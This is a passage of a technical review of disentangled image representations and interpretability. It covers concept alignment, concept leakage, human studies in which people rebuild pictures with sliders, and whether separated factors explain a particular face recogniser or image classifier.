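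*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin et al., 2021) describes an ideal network in which one neuron responds to lamps and another to beds, and all the information about lamps passes through the lamp neuron. A person could then see that the network classified a picture as a bedroom because it contained a bed and a lamp. The paper lists this ideal among the field's open challenges and mentions the separation of identity and pose in faces as an early step towards it.

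### Causes without names

Cars3D fits the argument well because people can name both of its factors. For images in general, *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) distinguishes the factors that produce an image from the concepts a person uses to describe it. A colour-blind person may have no concept for a difference in wavelength that changes the picture. Most people know nothing about the biological processes that make an apple look ripe, but they understand redness, which Marconato and colleagues do not count among the causes of the apple's appearance. Concepts also differ between people. For example, "intraepithelial" may be essential to a doctor and meaningless to a patient.

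Whitney also limits the claim to data that resemble everyday experience. In an imaginary set of videos, each pixel's hue changes by an amount that depends on the number of letters in the Arabic name of the object it shows. The most disentangled code would follow this rule exactly, but most English speakers would find a table of objects and colour changes easier to read. In a more realistic example, the best single number for predicting share prices might blend public opinion, consumer confidence and expectations about interest rates. Three separate numbers would be easier to understand, even if they predicted prices less well.

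Rudin and colleagues give examples from scientific images. In materials science, nobody has yet defined many of the geometric patterns that determine a material's properties. In photographs of skin lesions, the attributes doctors have labelled may not include the main concept a network uses to recognise malignant lesions. Unsupervised methods can also find parts that people don't recognise. One trained on photographs of house numbers found stroke-like shapes instead of digits.

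People have words for many facial expressions and poses, but they usually refer to an identity by a proper name. A friend who hears "Anna" knows whose face is in the picture, but a stranger can't tell from the name what she looks like. People who recognise Anna can name some of her distinguishing features, such as a wide jaw, but they may not be able to list enough for a stranger to recognise her.

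Whether training can give each factor its own part of the code depends on the supervision. With identity labels, the best methods separate car and viewpoint almost perfectly on Cars3D, but information still leaks between the parts on celebrity photographs. Images alone don't determine the factors. Training on related images can guarantee a separation, but only under assumptions that face collections break, and the guarantee often covers only whole blocks. Even if the separation were perfect, a person might not be able to interpret the result.

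### Concept alignment

Marconato and colleagues treat interpretability as a problem of transferring names. Suppose a person has a knob for each concept and a display of the numbers in the machine's code. Turning the colour knob changes the colour of the pictured object. If one number on the display then changes in a way the person can follow, the person can call that number "colour" too.

The machine's code is aligned with the person's concepts if each number in it has the form

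M_j = μ_j(G_π(j), N_j),

where M_j is the number, G_π(j) is the one concept it follows, N_j is independent noise, and μ_j is the function that connects them. Concept alignment requires two conditions:

- **One factor per part.** As long as G_π(j) stays fixed, M_j stays the same, whatever happens to the other factors.
- **A monotonic relation.** As G_π(j) increases, the average of M_j over the noise either always rises or always falls.

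Marconato and colleagues prove that having one factor per part is equivalent to disentanglement. They define disentanglement by holding one factor fixed, forcing the others to change, and measuring how far the distribution of M_j moves. The distance is zero for every such change exactly when M_j depends only on the fixed factor. Alignment is strictly stronger than disentanglement, because disentanglement does not restrict the shape of μ_j, which could give several values of the factor the same number or shuffle the values arbitrarily.

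Alignment is a stronger condition than separation, and the difference grows with the number of values the factor can take. For a factor with two values, such as glasses or no glasses, every one-to-one relation is monotonic, so a number that separates the factor without loss is also aligned with it. With three values, two of the six possible orders are monotonic. With 24 values, only two of about 6 × 10²³ orders are monotonic.

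Marconato and colleagues do not think communication strictly requires perfect alignment. People understand one another without agreeing exactly on what their words mean, and concepts that never come up in an explanation do not need to be aligned. Alignment is also not enough if the person is inattentive or has too much information to take in.

### A dial with shuffled angles

The missing condition matters even for Cars3D. A content code could have one number for the camera's height and another, from 0 to 23, for its direction. If the directions are in order, each step turns the camera by another 15°. But the 24 directions could instead be shuffled once, with the same shuffled order used for every car. Direction number 0 might then show the car from 195°, number 1 from 30°, number 2 from 285° and number 3 from 120°.

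All the cars share this order, so it does not cause the reference ambiguity, in which each car has its own convention. The encoder and generator both use the shuffled order, so the reconstructions are as good as before.

| Test | Ordered dial | Shuffled dial |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the car, given the content code | chance | chance |
| Flexible probe for the direction | 100% | 100% |
| Swap test | correct view | correct view |
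| Mutual information gap for the direction | 1 | 1 |
| Straight-line fit from dial to angle (R²) | 1 | about 0.04 on average |
| Can a person predict the next view? | yes | no |

Leakage is zero, and the code holds all the information about the direction. Yet someone who turns the shuffled dial from 0 to 1 and then to 2 cannot predict what position 3 will show. Of the automatic tests, only the straight-line fit distinguishes the two dials.

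Some definitions of interpretability would also accept the shuffled dial. Do and Tran call a code fully interpretable with respect to a labelled factor y if

I(z; y) = H(z) = H(y).

For either dial, all three quantities are log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. The condition requires only that the code be an invertible function of the factor, and a shuffle is invertible. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) describes the goal of disentanglement as a more bijective, or one-to-one, relation between neurons and concepts, and the shuffled dial is already fully one-to-one.

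One could reply that a person only needs to write down a table with 24 rows. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) gives a definition that supports this reply. Under this definition, a function is interpretable to a user if applying it and translating the output into the user's terms always gives the same result as translating the input and letting the user work out the answer. It follows that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation, although Barbiero and colleagues add that not every user will find it easy to understand.

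For 24 positions, the table is a reasonable answer. It is less useful for a direction that isn't in the table. On an ordered dial, a view from 7.5° should lie halfway between positions 0 and 1, but on the shuffled dial there is no reason to expect it there. Tables also grow quickly. A table for shuffled combinations of direction and height would need 96 rows, and one for a code of 256 numbers would need about 10⁷⁷, even if each number had only two possible values.

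The monotonic condition also rules out some dials that people could easily learn to use. If each step turned the camera by 105°, the views would run 0°, 105°, 210°, 315°, 60° and so on. This dial would reach all 24 directions in an order that is far from monotonic, but a person would probably notice the pattern after a few steps. Marconato and colleagues chose the condition as a conservative way to guarantee that names can be transferred, and they allow for stricter versions in particular applications.

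### Blended concepts that stay readable

Some codes mix concepts and are still readable. For example, the two numbers cos θ and sin θ encode the direction of a compass needle as the position of its tip. Each number rises and falls as the needle turns, so neither is monotonic in the angle. The two numbers also carry equal information about the angle, so the mutual information gap is zero. Anyone who plots them as a point can still read the direction.

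Marconato and colleagues cover such cases with block-wise alignment. Each block of numbers must depend on only one block of concepts, but the numbers within a block can mix those concepts. The relation between the two blocks must be invertible. It must also be simulatable, meaning that a person can anticipate how a change in the concepts changes the numbers. Polar coordinates for an object's position meet these conditions, as does a row of zeros and ones that encodes which of several shapes an object has.

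Colour is another familiar example. *Where and What?* notes that it can be described by amounts of red, green and blue, or by hue, saturation and brightness. Brightness depends on the amounts of red, green and blue together, so each description mixes quantities that the other separates. People use both, and unsupervised training alone gives a network no information about which one they want.

Blending works less well for unrelated concepts. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a block mixes the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky, so a longer nose might change the numbers for the sky. Even related concepts can be hard to follow if the mixing is complicated. Some maps of an object's position bend the grid so much that a person could not predict where a point would go, even though the map is invertible. Which relations people can follow depends on their abilities and knowledge,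 so Marconato and colleagues leave this question to user studies.

### Reading an identity code

An identity code of 256 numbers is also a block. If the separation is perfect, the code depends only on who is in the picture, so an observer can reasonably call the whole block "identity". But block-wise alignment also requires that the observer can anticipate how the 256 numbers would change if the nose were longer, and separating identity from pose does nothing to ensure this.

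The numbers in the block don't have fixed meanings. As in the bilinear model, one can mix the numbers within all the stored identity vectors of a model like LORD without changing the pictures, as long as the generator's weights undo the mixing. Anyone who had worked out what a particular number meant would then have to work it out again.

It is still possible to identify whose code it is by finding the closest stored vector. For the 163 training cars of Cars3D, this gives at most 7.3 bits, which a catalogue number would provide just as well. For a car outside the training set, the lookup gives only the most similar training car, without showing what the two have in common.

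To get beyond a lookup, one can search the code for attributes. For example, one could label the training cars as sports cars or not and fit a linear classifier to their identity vectors. But there are only 163 training cars and the vectors have 256 dimensions, so a linear classifier can fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, unless the vectors lie in a special arrangement. Success on the training cars is therefore not evidence that the code represents the attribute, and the classifier has to work on new cars. CelebA is less vulnerable to this problem because it has about 9,000 training identities.

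Suppose a classifier recognises beards on new faces. This gives a readable feature, but the feature is a weighted sum of many numbers in the code, and someone had to supply the word "beard" and the labelled examples. Many other classifiers could be fitted to the same code. The separation kept pose from interfering with any of them, but it did not single out beards as a feature. The classifier also does not show that the generator uses the same weighted sum to draw a beard.

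### Concept leakage

Interference of this kind is a known problem in concept-based models, which predict a set of named concepts and then use them to reach a decision. For example, a model might identify a bird's species from concepts such as "black wings". Concept leakage occurs when the number for one concept also contains information about something else. Rudin and colleagues point out that a network can predict every concept correctly without keeping the information about each one separate.

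Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with dSprites. An encoder learns the shape and size of a white figure from labels, while the figure always stays in the centre. Then the figure moves, and a new classifier predicts from the shape and size numbers alone whether the figure is closer to the top right or bottom left corner. The classifier does better than chance, so the two numbers must contain some information about position.

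They measure the leakage as

Λ = max E[log q(y | M)] − max E[log r(y)],

where y is the answer, M is the part of the code that should be irrelevant to it, q is a classifier that uses M, and r is one that ignores it. Λ is therefore the advantage that the best possible classifier gains from numbers that should be useless. Marconato and colleagues prove that it is zero if M contains no information about the factors that determine y. Concept leakage is thus a failure to separate factors, like identity information in a content code, and aligned codes don't have it.

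They also argue the converse, that zero leakage means M contains none of this information, but this doesn't follow. In the dSprites example, suppose the positions fill a square evenly, and the code reveals only how far the figure lies towards the bottom right or the top left. The code then gives no information about whether the figure is closer to the top right or the bottom left, so Λ is zero, although the code contains half the information needed to locate the figure. Like a probe, a leakage test detects only the kind of information it was designed to detect.

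A value of 0.8 for "black wings" should mean that the model assigns black wings a probability of 80%. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) explains that this reading fails if the value also contains other information, a problem called leakage, because part of the value may then reflect something other than the wings. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) separately measures leakage between concepts and leakage between the concepts and the final answer. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats leakage as a loss of both interpretability and the ability to correct a model by changing its concepts.

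*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage does not necessarily have these effects. Real lists of concepts are usually incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will often be inaccurate. The paper calls leakage benign if it supplies the missing information and stays separate from the part of the code that changes when a person corrects a concept.

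In one experiment on bird photographs, a model without such leakage used 22 named concepts and identified the species correctly 48% of the time. A second, leaky model also had 500 unnamed numbers and was right 73% of the time. During training, an additional loss penalized wrong answers it gave after someone had set all the concepts to their true values. It predicted the concepts about as well as the first model, and its answers improved when a person corrected the concepts. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five concepts with the largest weights in each model, and on average the two models shared 4.3 of them. Two copies of the first model, trained from different starting points, shared 4.5. Without the additional loss, the leaky model shared 2.0 with the first model.

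This is good evidence that unnamed information need not interfere with the named concepts, as long as it is kept in a separate part of the code. But at least some of the additional accuracy comes from the 500 numbers, and nobody knows what they represent. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial, but argues that a model restricted to the same incomplete list could not explain more. The experiment therefore supports separating named from unnamed information, but not the claim that everything in a separated code is interpretable.

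### Finding names with a few labels

Separation makes it easier to find out what a code means. Marconato and colleagues consider concepts that are either present or absent. If each concept has its own number, changing one concept at a time shows which number represents it, so 40 concepts require about 40 examples. If the code mixes the concepts in an arbitrary invertible way, finding out what it means may require an example of every combination, which is about a trillion for 40 concepts.

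Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, study how many labels are needed to match separated variables with human concepts. They assume an earlier method has recovered the variables, but in an unknown order and each on an unknown scale. Their method predicts each concept from all the variables, with a penalty that favours using only one of them, and then finds the best overall matching. For the linear version, they prove that the number of labelled examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables.

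Fokkema and colleagues tested this on rendered images of objects that varied in position, rotation, colour and lighting. With a linear fit on one encoder's codes, 34% of the matches were wrong after 20 labelled examples, 3% after 100 and none after 1,000. Reading the values of the matched concepts was harder. Even with 10,000 examples, the linear fit explained only 44% of their variance, and a neural network 65%. They also had to sort the encoder's 32 numbers into groups first, using networks trained to predict the true factors, which also requires labels.

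The relation between a number and its concept affects how many labels are needed. On a monotonic dial with 24 positions, a single labelled picture shows whether the angles run forwards or backwards, which determines the angle at every other position. The shuffled dial requires labelled pictures of at least 23 different angles, which takes about 67 pictures on average if they are chosen at random.

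Labels can also guide training from the start. Marconato and colleagues describe GlanceNets, which use a moderate number of concept labels to encourage both separation and a monotonic relation. These networks give no answer for pictures with unfamiliar concepts, where leakage would otherwise be likely. However, they are trained to match the factors that produced the image, which may not be the concepts of the person reading the code. Without labels, alignment remains a major challenge, according to *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025).

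### Training for simplicity

*Where and What?* tries to make codes more readable without labels, by assuming that concepts people understand tend to correspond to simple changes in a picture. During training, the method changes one number in the code and generates a picture before and after the change. A second network then has to estimate the code from each picture. Both estimates of the changed number have to be correct, but for each of the other numbers, only the average of the two estimates does. This encourages the generator to give each number an effect that is easy to recognise.

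The same assumption gives a way to choose among trained models. The method moves each number in a model's code through its range in small steps and adds up the perceptual differences between successive pictures. In an example with the wall and floor colours of Shapes3D, the total was lowest when each number controlled one colour, and it rose when the axes were rotated so that each number changed both. A test of statistical independence could not have distinguished the two codes.

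A score of this kind should also detect the shuffled dial. Going through all 24 positions of the ordered dial turns the camera by a total of 345°. Doing the same on a shuffled dial turns it by 2,160° on average, so the pictures change much more.

*Where and What?* tested the score on 1,800 models trained on dSprites. Its rank correlation with DCI disentanglement was 0.44 over all the models and 0.72 over those that used more than four numbers in their code. The correlation was lower over all the models because a model can get a good score by leaving some factors out of its code. These correlations make the score useful for choosing a model when there are no labels, but DCI disentanglement doesn't measure whether anyone can interpret the code.

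The method can also restrict each number's effect to one area of the picture. This suits a fringe of hair, which affects only the top of a face. It suits head pose and lighting less well because they can change almost every pixel, even though people can easily name both.

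## Experiments on whether people can read the factors

Papers on disentanglement mostly report automatic scores, but only experiments with people can show whether people can understand a code. Ross, Chen and colleagues wrote in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) that they knew of no earlier work comparing such scores with what people understand.

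### Rebuilding a picture with sliders

In the main task, a person sees two pictures from the same generator and one slider for each number in the code. Moving a slider immediately changes the first picture, and the person has to make it match the second. Someone who knows that the third slider sets the size can move it straight to the right place, while someone who doesn't has to search.

Ross and colleagues tested three models on dSprites and on a set of curves, each the sum of a straight line and a sine wave. Both datasets have five factors, and every model had five sliders. The models were an ordinary autoencoder, a variational autoencoder, and a "ground-truth" model whose sliders are the true factors, such as size and position. For each dataset, 15 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, tried to match five targets with each model, taking the models in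 random order. A match required 90% agreement between the pictures, and people could skip a target after trying for 30 seconds.

The measures were the share of targets reached, the time taken, the distance the sliders moved, the error accumulated along the way, and a difficulty rating from 1 to 7.

| Data | Model | DCI disentanglement | Targets reached | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.15 | 6.9 |
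| dSprites | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.51 | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4.2 |
| Curves | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.34 | 5.9 |
| Curves | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.63 | 4.1 |
| Curves | True factors | 1.00 | 0.83 | 4.0 |

People did far better with the true factors than with the autoencoder. Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, so they lowered the significance threshold from the usual 0.05 to 0.00011. The difference in targets reached between these two models was significant at that threshold on both datasets. The variational autoencoder came in between, but its differences from the other two were not significant at that threshold.

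Separation may not be the only reason for this result. People can also easily name the true factors, and these factors change the picture in a regular way, unlike a shuffled dial.

The variational autoencoder had a DCI disentanglement score of 0.40 on both datasets, but people found it almost as hard as the autoencoder on dSprites and about as easy as the true factors on the curves. Comments from a pilot study, in which three people thought aloud, suggest why. On the curves, slope and height each had their own slider. On dSprites, two sliders moved the shape diagonally, roughly as if the axes had been rotated by 45 degrees, and the person using them found this confusing.

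### Why showing one dimension at a time failed

Papers often illustrate a code by changing one number and showing the resulting row of pictures. Ross and colleagues also tested this kind of display. People saw a picture and had to say whether one hidden number in its code was low, medium or high. To help them, the screen showed either rows of pictures in which that number changed or groups of examples for each level. Each combination of display and dataset again had 15 people. They first had to answer practice questions correctly, and 71% did so with the rows and 91% with the groups.

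None of the differences between models passed the corrected significance threshold. For the curves with groups of examples, people were right 81% of the time with the autoencoder, which is the entangled model, and 65% of the time with the true factors (p = 0.003). People were about equally confident with every model.

The comments explain much of this. People could match pictures by appearance without working out what the number meant, which one participant called "blind trust". The autoencoder sometimes made matching easy because its examples for a given level looked much alike. Some of the true factors made matching nearly impossible. A shape turned by almost a full circle looks the same as one that has barely turned, so people can't tell "high" rotation from "low", even though rotation has its own number. Changing a wave's frequency also has no visible effect if the wave is almost flat.

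The layout also mattered. When the pictures were shown in a horizontal row, people struggled to judge a shape's horizontal position but judged its vertical position almost perfectly. A printed row of faces could mislead readers in the same ways, so it is weak evidence that anyone could use the code.

### Choosing the digit

For handwritten digits, Ross and colleagues compared five learned models. One, which they call semi-supervised, is trained with digit labels. It has ten buttons for choosing the digit and five sliders for the handwriting. If the digit is treated as the identity and the handwriting as the content, this is a class-supervised model with separate codes. It also penalises total correlation among the sliders. Another model has the same penalty but no digit buttons.

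For each model, a separate group of 15 people tried to match seven targets. A match now required 75% overlap, and people could skip a target after 45 seconds.

| Model | Targets reached | Difficulty | Accumulated error (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.38 | 5.6 | 15.7 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 5.9 | 18.6 |
| InfoGAN | 0.51 | 5.7 | 21.3 |
| Total correlation penalty | 0.62 | 5.0 | 16.0 |
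| Same penalty, with digit buttons | 0.73 | 3.4 | 6.3 |

The autoencoder and the model with digit buttons differed significantly only in accumulated error. The differences in targets reached (p = 0.0006) and difficulty (p = 0.001) missed the corrected threshold. But the correction is strict, and a rough 95% interval for the difference in targets reached is 0.2 to 0.5, so that advantage is probably real.

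The comparison between the last two rows matters most for identity and content, because the buttons are the main difference between those models. The share of targets reached rises by only 0.11, which could easily be chance with 15 people per model. The drop in difficulty from 5.0 to 3.4 is more convincing, but it would not pass the corrected threshold either.

Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who matched no targets, partly because several people never noticed the buttons. This rule probably made the worst models look better. In the versions with ten sliders, they kept 88% of the people who used the model with buttons but only 42% of those who used the autoencoder. The people they kept matched 71% and 35% of the targets, respectively. If the excluded people are counted as having matched none, these figures drop to about 62% and 15%.

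People might also do well with a model because it can draw fewer different pictures, which leaves less to search. Ross and colleagues point out that people did better with the model with buttons than with the one without them, even though the model with buttons reproduces digits more accurately and so probably has more pictures to search.

### The names people gave the sliders

Ten computer science students also used three of the digit models while thinking aloud, and could type a name next to each control. Five of the students had models with five sliders. For some of the controls, the table lists every name they gave.

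| Model | Control | Names |
|---|---|---|
| With digit buttons | Buttons | number; Digit; Class; digit |
| With digit buttons | Slider 2 | ccw; LR Skew; Rotation; rotate; skew rotate cw/ccw |
| With digit buttons | Slider 1 | up; Widthish; paint white; rotate cw, change focus |
| Total correlation penalty | Slider 1 | thickness; 0-1; closedness; 2-0 |
| Total correlation penalty | Slider 4 | add bottom left; 3-5-6; 3-5-blob |
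| Autoencoder | Slider 2 | thickness |

People agreed on the buttons and on the slider for rotation ("ccw" means counterclockwise), but not on slider 1 of the same model. Without the buttons, people gave names such as "3-5-6", which describe one digit turning into another, so the slider mixed identity with handwriting. No autoencoder slider got more than one name.

Nine of the ten students found the model with buttons the easiest to understand, largely because it "let you choose the number". With the autoencoder, people tended to give up on working out what the sliders meant and just moved each one until the agreement figure stopped rising. One said this took so little thought that you could hold a conversation at the same time.

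The buttons were easy to read because each stands for a digit that everybody knows. An identity code like LORD's has no such buttons, so this experiment doesn't show that people could read one. It is better evidence that people can read content once identity has its own control, though the students understood only some of the sliders. Ross and colleagues did not measure how much the handwriting sliders reveal about the digit.

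The codes were also small. Students with five sliders rated their understanding of the model with buttons at 3.6 out of 5, and those with ten sliders rated it at 2.4. Students with ten sliders reached almost the same share of targets as those with five, but several of the ten sliders had almost no effect, and students gave these names such as "nothing" and "ignore", so they were effectively using fewer than ten.

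### Sliders for faces

*GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022) used a similar task with faces. Using between one and ten sliders, 138 people recreated target faces from the face generator StyleGAN2. The sliders came from GANSpace, which finds the directions in which the generator's codes vary most. Each additional slider increased the number of actions people took by about 19% and reduced the odds of a higher interpretability rating by about a third. Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders at once, whereas LORD's content code has 128 numbers.

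Dang and colleagues also tested sliders with a strip of five preview pictures. People needed fewer actions with these, but there was no evidence that they were faster or more accurate. Of the 78 people who suggested improvements, 35% wanted labels on the sliders. Everyone used the same generator, so the study can't show whether a better-separated code would have helped.

A few well-chosen numbers can be very easy to interpret. *Explaining in Style* (2021) describes StylEx, which trains a face generator together with a classifier, such as one that judges whether a person looks old or young. It then picks the numbers in the generator that affect the classifier most. People watched animations of one number changing, then chose which of two other animations showed the same change. For the top six numbers, they were right 98% of the time with the age classifier and 96% with a gender classifier.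 With an earlier method of choosing numbers, applied to an ordinary StyleGAN2, they were right 85% and 78% of the time.

People can do this test by matching appearance, so the second part of the study is more informative. In it, other people described each change in one to four words. For every number but one, all the descriptions shared a word, and everyone wrote "glasses" for the top number of the age classifier. This is strong evidence that people can name what a single number changes, but it does not cover the many numbers that StylEx did not pick.

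People can also start with a named concept and look for the direction that matches it. In Evirgen and Chen's *GANravel* (2023), a user who wants to add glasses picks example faces with glasses. If the resulting direction also makes the face older, the user can give more weight to young people with glasses. If the direction also closes the mouth, the user can paint over the mouth to exclude it. In a study with 16 people, the directions for glasses, smiling and age were better separated than those from existing methods. One measure was whether the edited face still showed the same person. The users supplied the concepts, so the study shows that people can notice and repair entanglement, but not that they can read a code as it comes out of training.

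None of these experiments gave people a face model with separate identity and content codes. Ross and colleagues' task could be adapted to do this. One group would use a content code's sliders to rebuild a face's pose and expression while the identity code stayed fixed, and a second group would do the same with an ordinary autoencoder.

### The same word in a kitchen and at a lake

An experiment with scenes comes closer to testing whether content keeps its meaning when the identity changes. In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) used BigGAN, which generates images from a class, such as kitchen or lake, and a code for everything else. They moved the code in many directions and collected 5,120 written descriptions of how the pictures changed. They then used linear regression to find a direction for each common word in the descriptions.

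To test these directions, Schwettmann and colleagues showed people a picture and four altered versions, and asked which version had become, for example, "brighter". People chose correctly 66% of the time when the direction came from the same class as the picture, but only 39% when it came from another class, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of this drop is unavoidable because some concepts don't apply to every class. Kitchen appliances, for example, don't belong in a lake. But some words did not transfer even though people had used them for both classes, and the researchers suggest that BigGAN has not entirely separated the concept from the class.

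Among the most frequent words, people recognised those for attributes such as colour and brightness 79% of the time, but those for geometry, such as "angle", only 47% of the time. This is discouraging for content codes, which include pose, because pose is also geometric.

Schwettmann and colleagues also measured, in two ways, how well people agreed when describing the same change. By both measures, people agreed slightly less about GANSpace directions than about random ones. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) replaces GANSpace with a method that produces named directions, because many GANSpace directions remain entangled.

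### Small changes that mislead

Even a slight leak can mislead people. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) showed people pictures of abstract animals and asked which of five attributes a classifier relied on. One group saw animals change gradually as the classifier's score rose. Another saw an ordinary grid of pictures sorted by score, and a third saw highlighted regions for concepts that an algorithm had found in the classifier. The study had 240 participants, 192 after exclusions.

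The first group was right 84.5% of the time and the second 80.8%, which is not a significant difference. The third group was right only 32.2% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. One problem was that an animal's colour and shape occupy the same region, so highlighting that region doesn't show which one matters.

The classifier did not systematically use the background colour. In the gradually changing pictures, the background shifted by only 0.045 on average, compared with 0.44 to 0.66 for the attributes that mattered. Even so, 21 people noticed the shift, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. The group with the ordinary grid judged the background correctly 96% of the time, and the group with the changing pictures 79%. A pose slider that also slightly widens the face could mislead people in the same way, even if a probe found very little leakage.

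## Whether the factors are features of the model being explained

People can interpret some separated factors, such as one that represents rotation or one that represents which digit is shown. Whether this helps them understand a particular model depends on how the factors relate to that model. Suppose a phone's face recognition rejects its owner one evening, and she wants to know whether the lighting was the cause. Someone shows her a code for the image in which one number represents lighting. That number could be a step in the phone's own computation, or it could come from a different network trained on similar photographs, or from an attempt to separate the recogniser's internal numbers into factors after training.

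### Models that compute their output from the codes

The codes explain the most when the model has nothing else to work with. A recogniser might compute an identity code e(x) from the new picture x and unlock the phone if

‖e(x) − e(x₀)‖ < t,

where x₀ is the owner's stored picture and t is a fixed threshold. If the identity code does not respond to lighting, the lighting cannot have caused the rejection. This is a correct answer about her phone, and it doesn't require anyone to know what the individual numbers in the identity code mean.

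Ruling out a cause of the rejection is easier than finding one, because finding one requires reading the identity code, and separating that code from the content does not make it readable. The code also explains only the last step, so comparing the two codes would not reveal whether the encoder relied on, for example, the owner's hairline. Even a slight leak of content into the identity code could matter, because a trace of lighting can tip a decision already close to the threshold.

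Some face recognisers have separated parts. *Causality-Inspired Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) mentions one by Han and colleagues that generates a kernel, a set of filter weights, from each face and splits the kernel in two. But ArcFace and similar recognisers produce a single vector for each face, so their decisions have to be explained another way.

### A second network trained on the same photographs

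Suppose a beta-VAE is trained on the photographs from which the phone's recogniser learned, and one of the numbers it uses to encode each photograph follows the lighting. This describes the photographs, but it may reveal nothing about the phone. One recogniser trained on these photographs might disregard lighting, while another might reject people in dim light. The beta-VAE receives no information from either recogniser, so it would be the same whichever one the phone used and cannot show the owner which one she has.

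Its generator can still serve as a measuring instrument. It could draw the owner in bright and dim light, and she could give both pictures to the recogniser and compare the scores:

s(G(e, c′)) − s(G(e, c)),

where s is the recogniser's similarity score, e is her identity code, and c and c′ are content codes for the two kinds of light. The evidence now comes from the recogniser itself. But if the generator also narrows her face slightly when it dims the light, she may blame the lighting for a drop that the narrower face caused.

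*Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2021) also uses a second network, in this case to compare with monkeys' brains. It compares the dimensions of beta-VAEs trained on faces with recordings from 159 face-selective neurons in macaques. Single neurons tended to match single dimensions, which represented properties such as age and gender. The match was closer than for networks trained to classify images or for a hand-built face model. Higgins and colleagues also used the beta-VAE to reconstruct new faces from the signals of a handful of neurons, and they suggest that the brain may learn with a similar objective.

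The one-to-one match is informative because rotating the code's axes would have destroyed it but preserved all the information in the code. But the match is a correlation, and two systems may both come to represent age because faces vary in age, even if the systems learn in different ways. Age and gender are also closer to identity than to content, so the match is not evidence that the brain separates identity from content.

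In *Explaining face representation in the primate brain using different computational models*, Chang, Egger and colleagues (2021) found a different ranking for neurons in the same area. The hand-built face model explained the responses better than all but one of the other models. The two results are compatible, because a combination of many dimensions can predict a neuron's responses well even when no single dimension matches the neuron. Networks trained to identify faces did poorly, largely because lighting and other factors unrelated to identity affect their units less than they affect the neurons. Systems that process the same kind of picture can therefore differ in how strongly they respond to the factor the phone's owner is asking about.

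### Splitting the features of a trained network

A third approach starts from the numbers the existing network computes. Ngweta, Maity and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Disentanglement of Style and Content in Visual Representations*, propose a method called PISCO that needs no new encoder. They assume that a network's features u are a linear mixture of the true factors z,

u = Az,

where the matrix A loses no information. They then make altered copies of each picture, for example by rotating it, and record how the features change. Their "style" is what the alterations change, which is the content here. What remains is the identity code, with the kind of object as the identity.

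To find a number for rotation, PISCO labels the originals −1 and the rotated copies +1 and fits a linear regression that predicts the label from the features. To find the identity code, it looks for directions q, each of length 1, with a high value of

average of (q·u)² − λ × average of (q·δ)²,

where δ is the change in the features between a picture and its altered copy, and λ is a weight. The first term favours directions that carry a lot of the variation between pictures. The second penalises directions that respond to the alterations.

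Suppose a network has only two features, u₁ = e + c and u₂ = e − c, where e is the kind of object and c is the rotation. The factors are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the alterations produce a mean squared change of 1 in c. The direction (u₁ + u₂)/√2 equals √2 e and scores 2, because rotating the picture doesn't change it. The direction (u₁ − u₂)/√2 equals √2 c and scores 2 − 2λ, which is zero at λ = 1. Without the altered copies, the two directions would tie at 2.

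Ngweta and colleagues prove that with enough data and a very large λ, this method recovers each altered factor up to its scale and the identity code up to an invertible linear map. So one number represents rotation, and it has that label because people chose to rotate the images, while the numbers in the identity code remain mixed with one another.

The table gives PISCO's results at λ = 1 on the photographs of CIFAR-10, using features from a ResNet-18, a common image network, trained on ImageNet. "Match" is the correlation between the alteration and the number that represents it or, for the original features, the single feature that correlates best with it. "Leak" is the typical correlation between the alteration and the numbers in the identity code, or the original features.

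| Alteration | Match, before | Match, after | Leak, before | Leak, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Contrast | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Saturation | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Blur | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The small average correlation with rotation can hide leakage that a probe would find, because the identity code has about 480 numbers and a probe can combine them. If these numbers were uncorrelated with one another and each had a correlation of 0.029 with rotation, a linear probe could explain 480 × 0.029², or about 40%, of the variance in rotation.

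The split does make classifiers more robust. Ngweta and colleagues trained a classifier on ordinary pictures. Its accuracy on rotated pictures was 67.8% with the original features and 73.7% with the identity code alone, while its accuracy on unrotated pictures barely changed (87.3% and 87.0%). With a larger λ of 50, the identity code's accuracy on unrotated pictures fell to 82.6%. On ImageNet, they fitted the split with pictures redrawn in two artistic styles, and it also improved accuracy on two similar styles that they had not used. For one of these, a sketch style, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 51.8%.

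These were new classifiers, however, so the results do not show whether the original network used the rotation number to classify pictures. That would be easy to check, because the last step of such a network is a weighted sum of its features. One could set the rotation number to its average, leave the other features unchanged, and measure how often the original network's classification changes.

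### Borrowing a recogniser's identity vector

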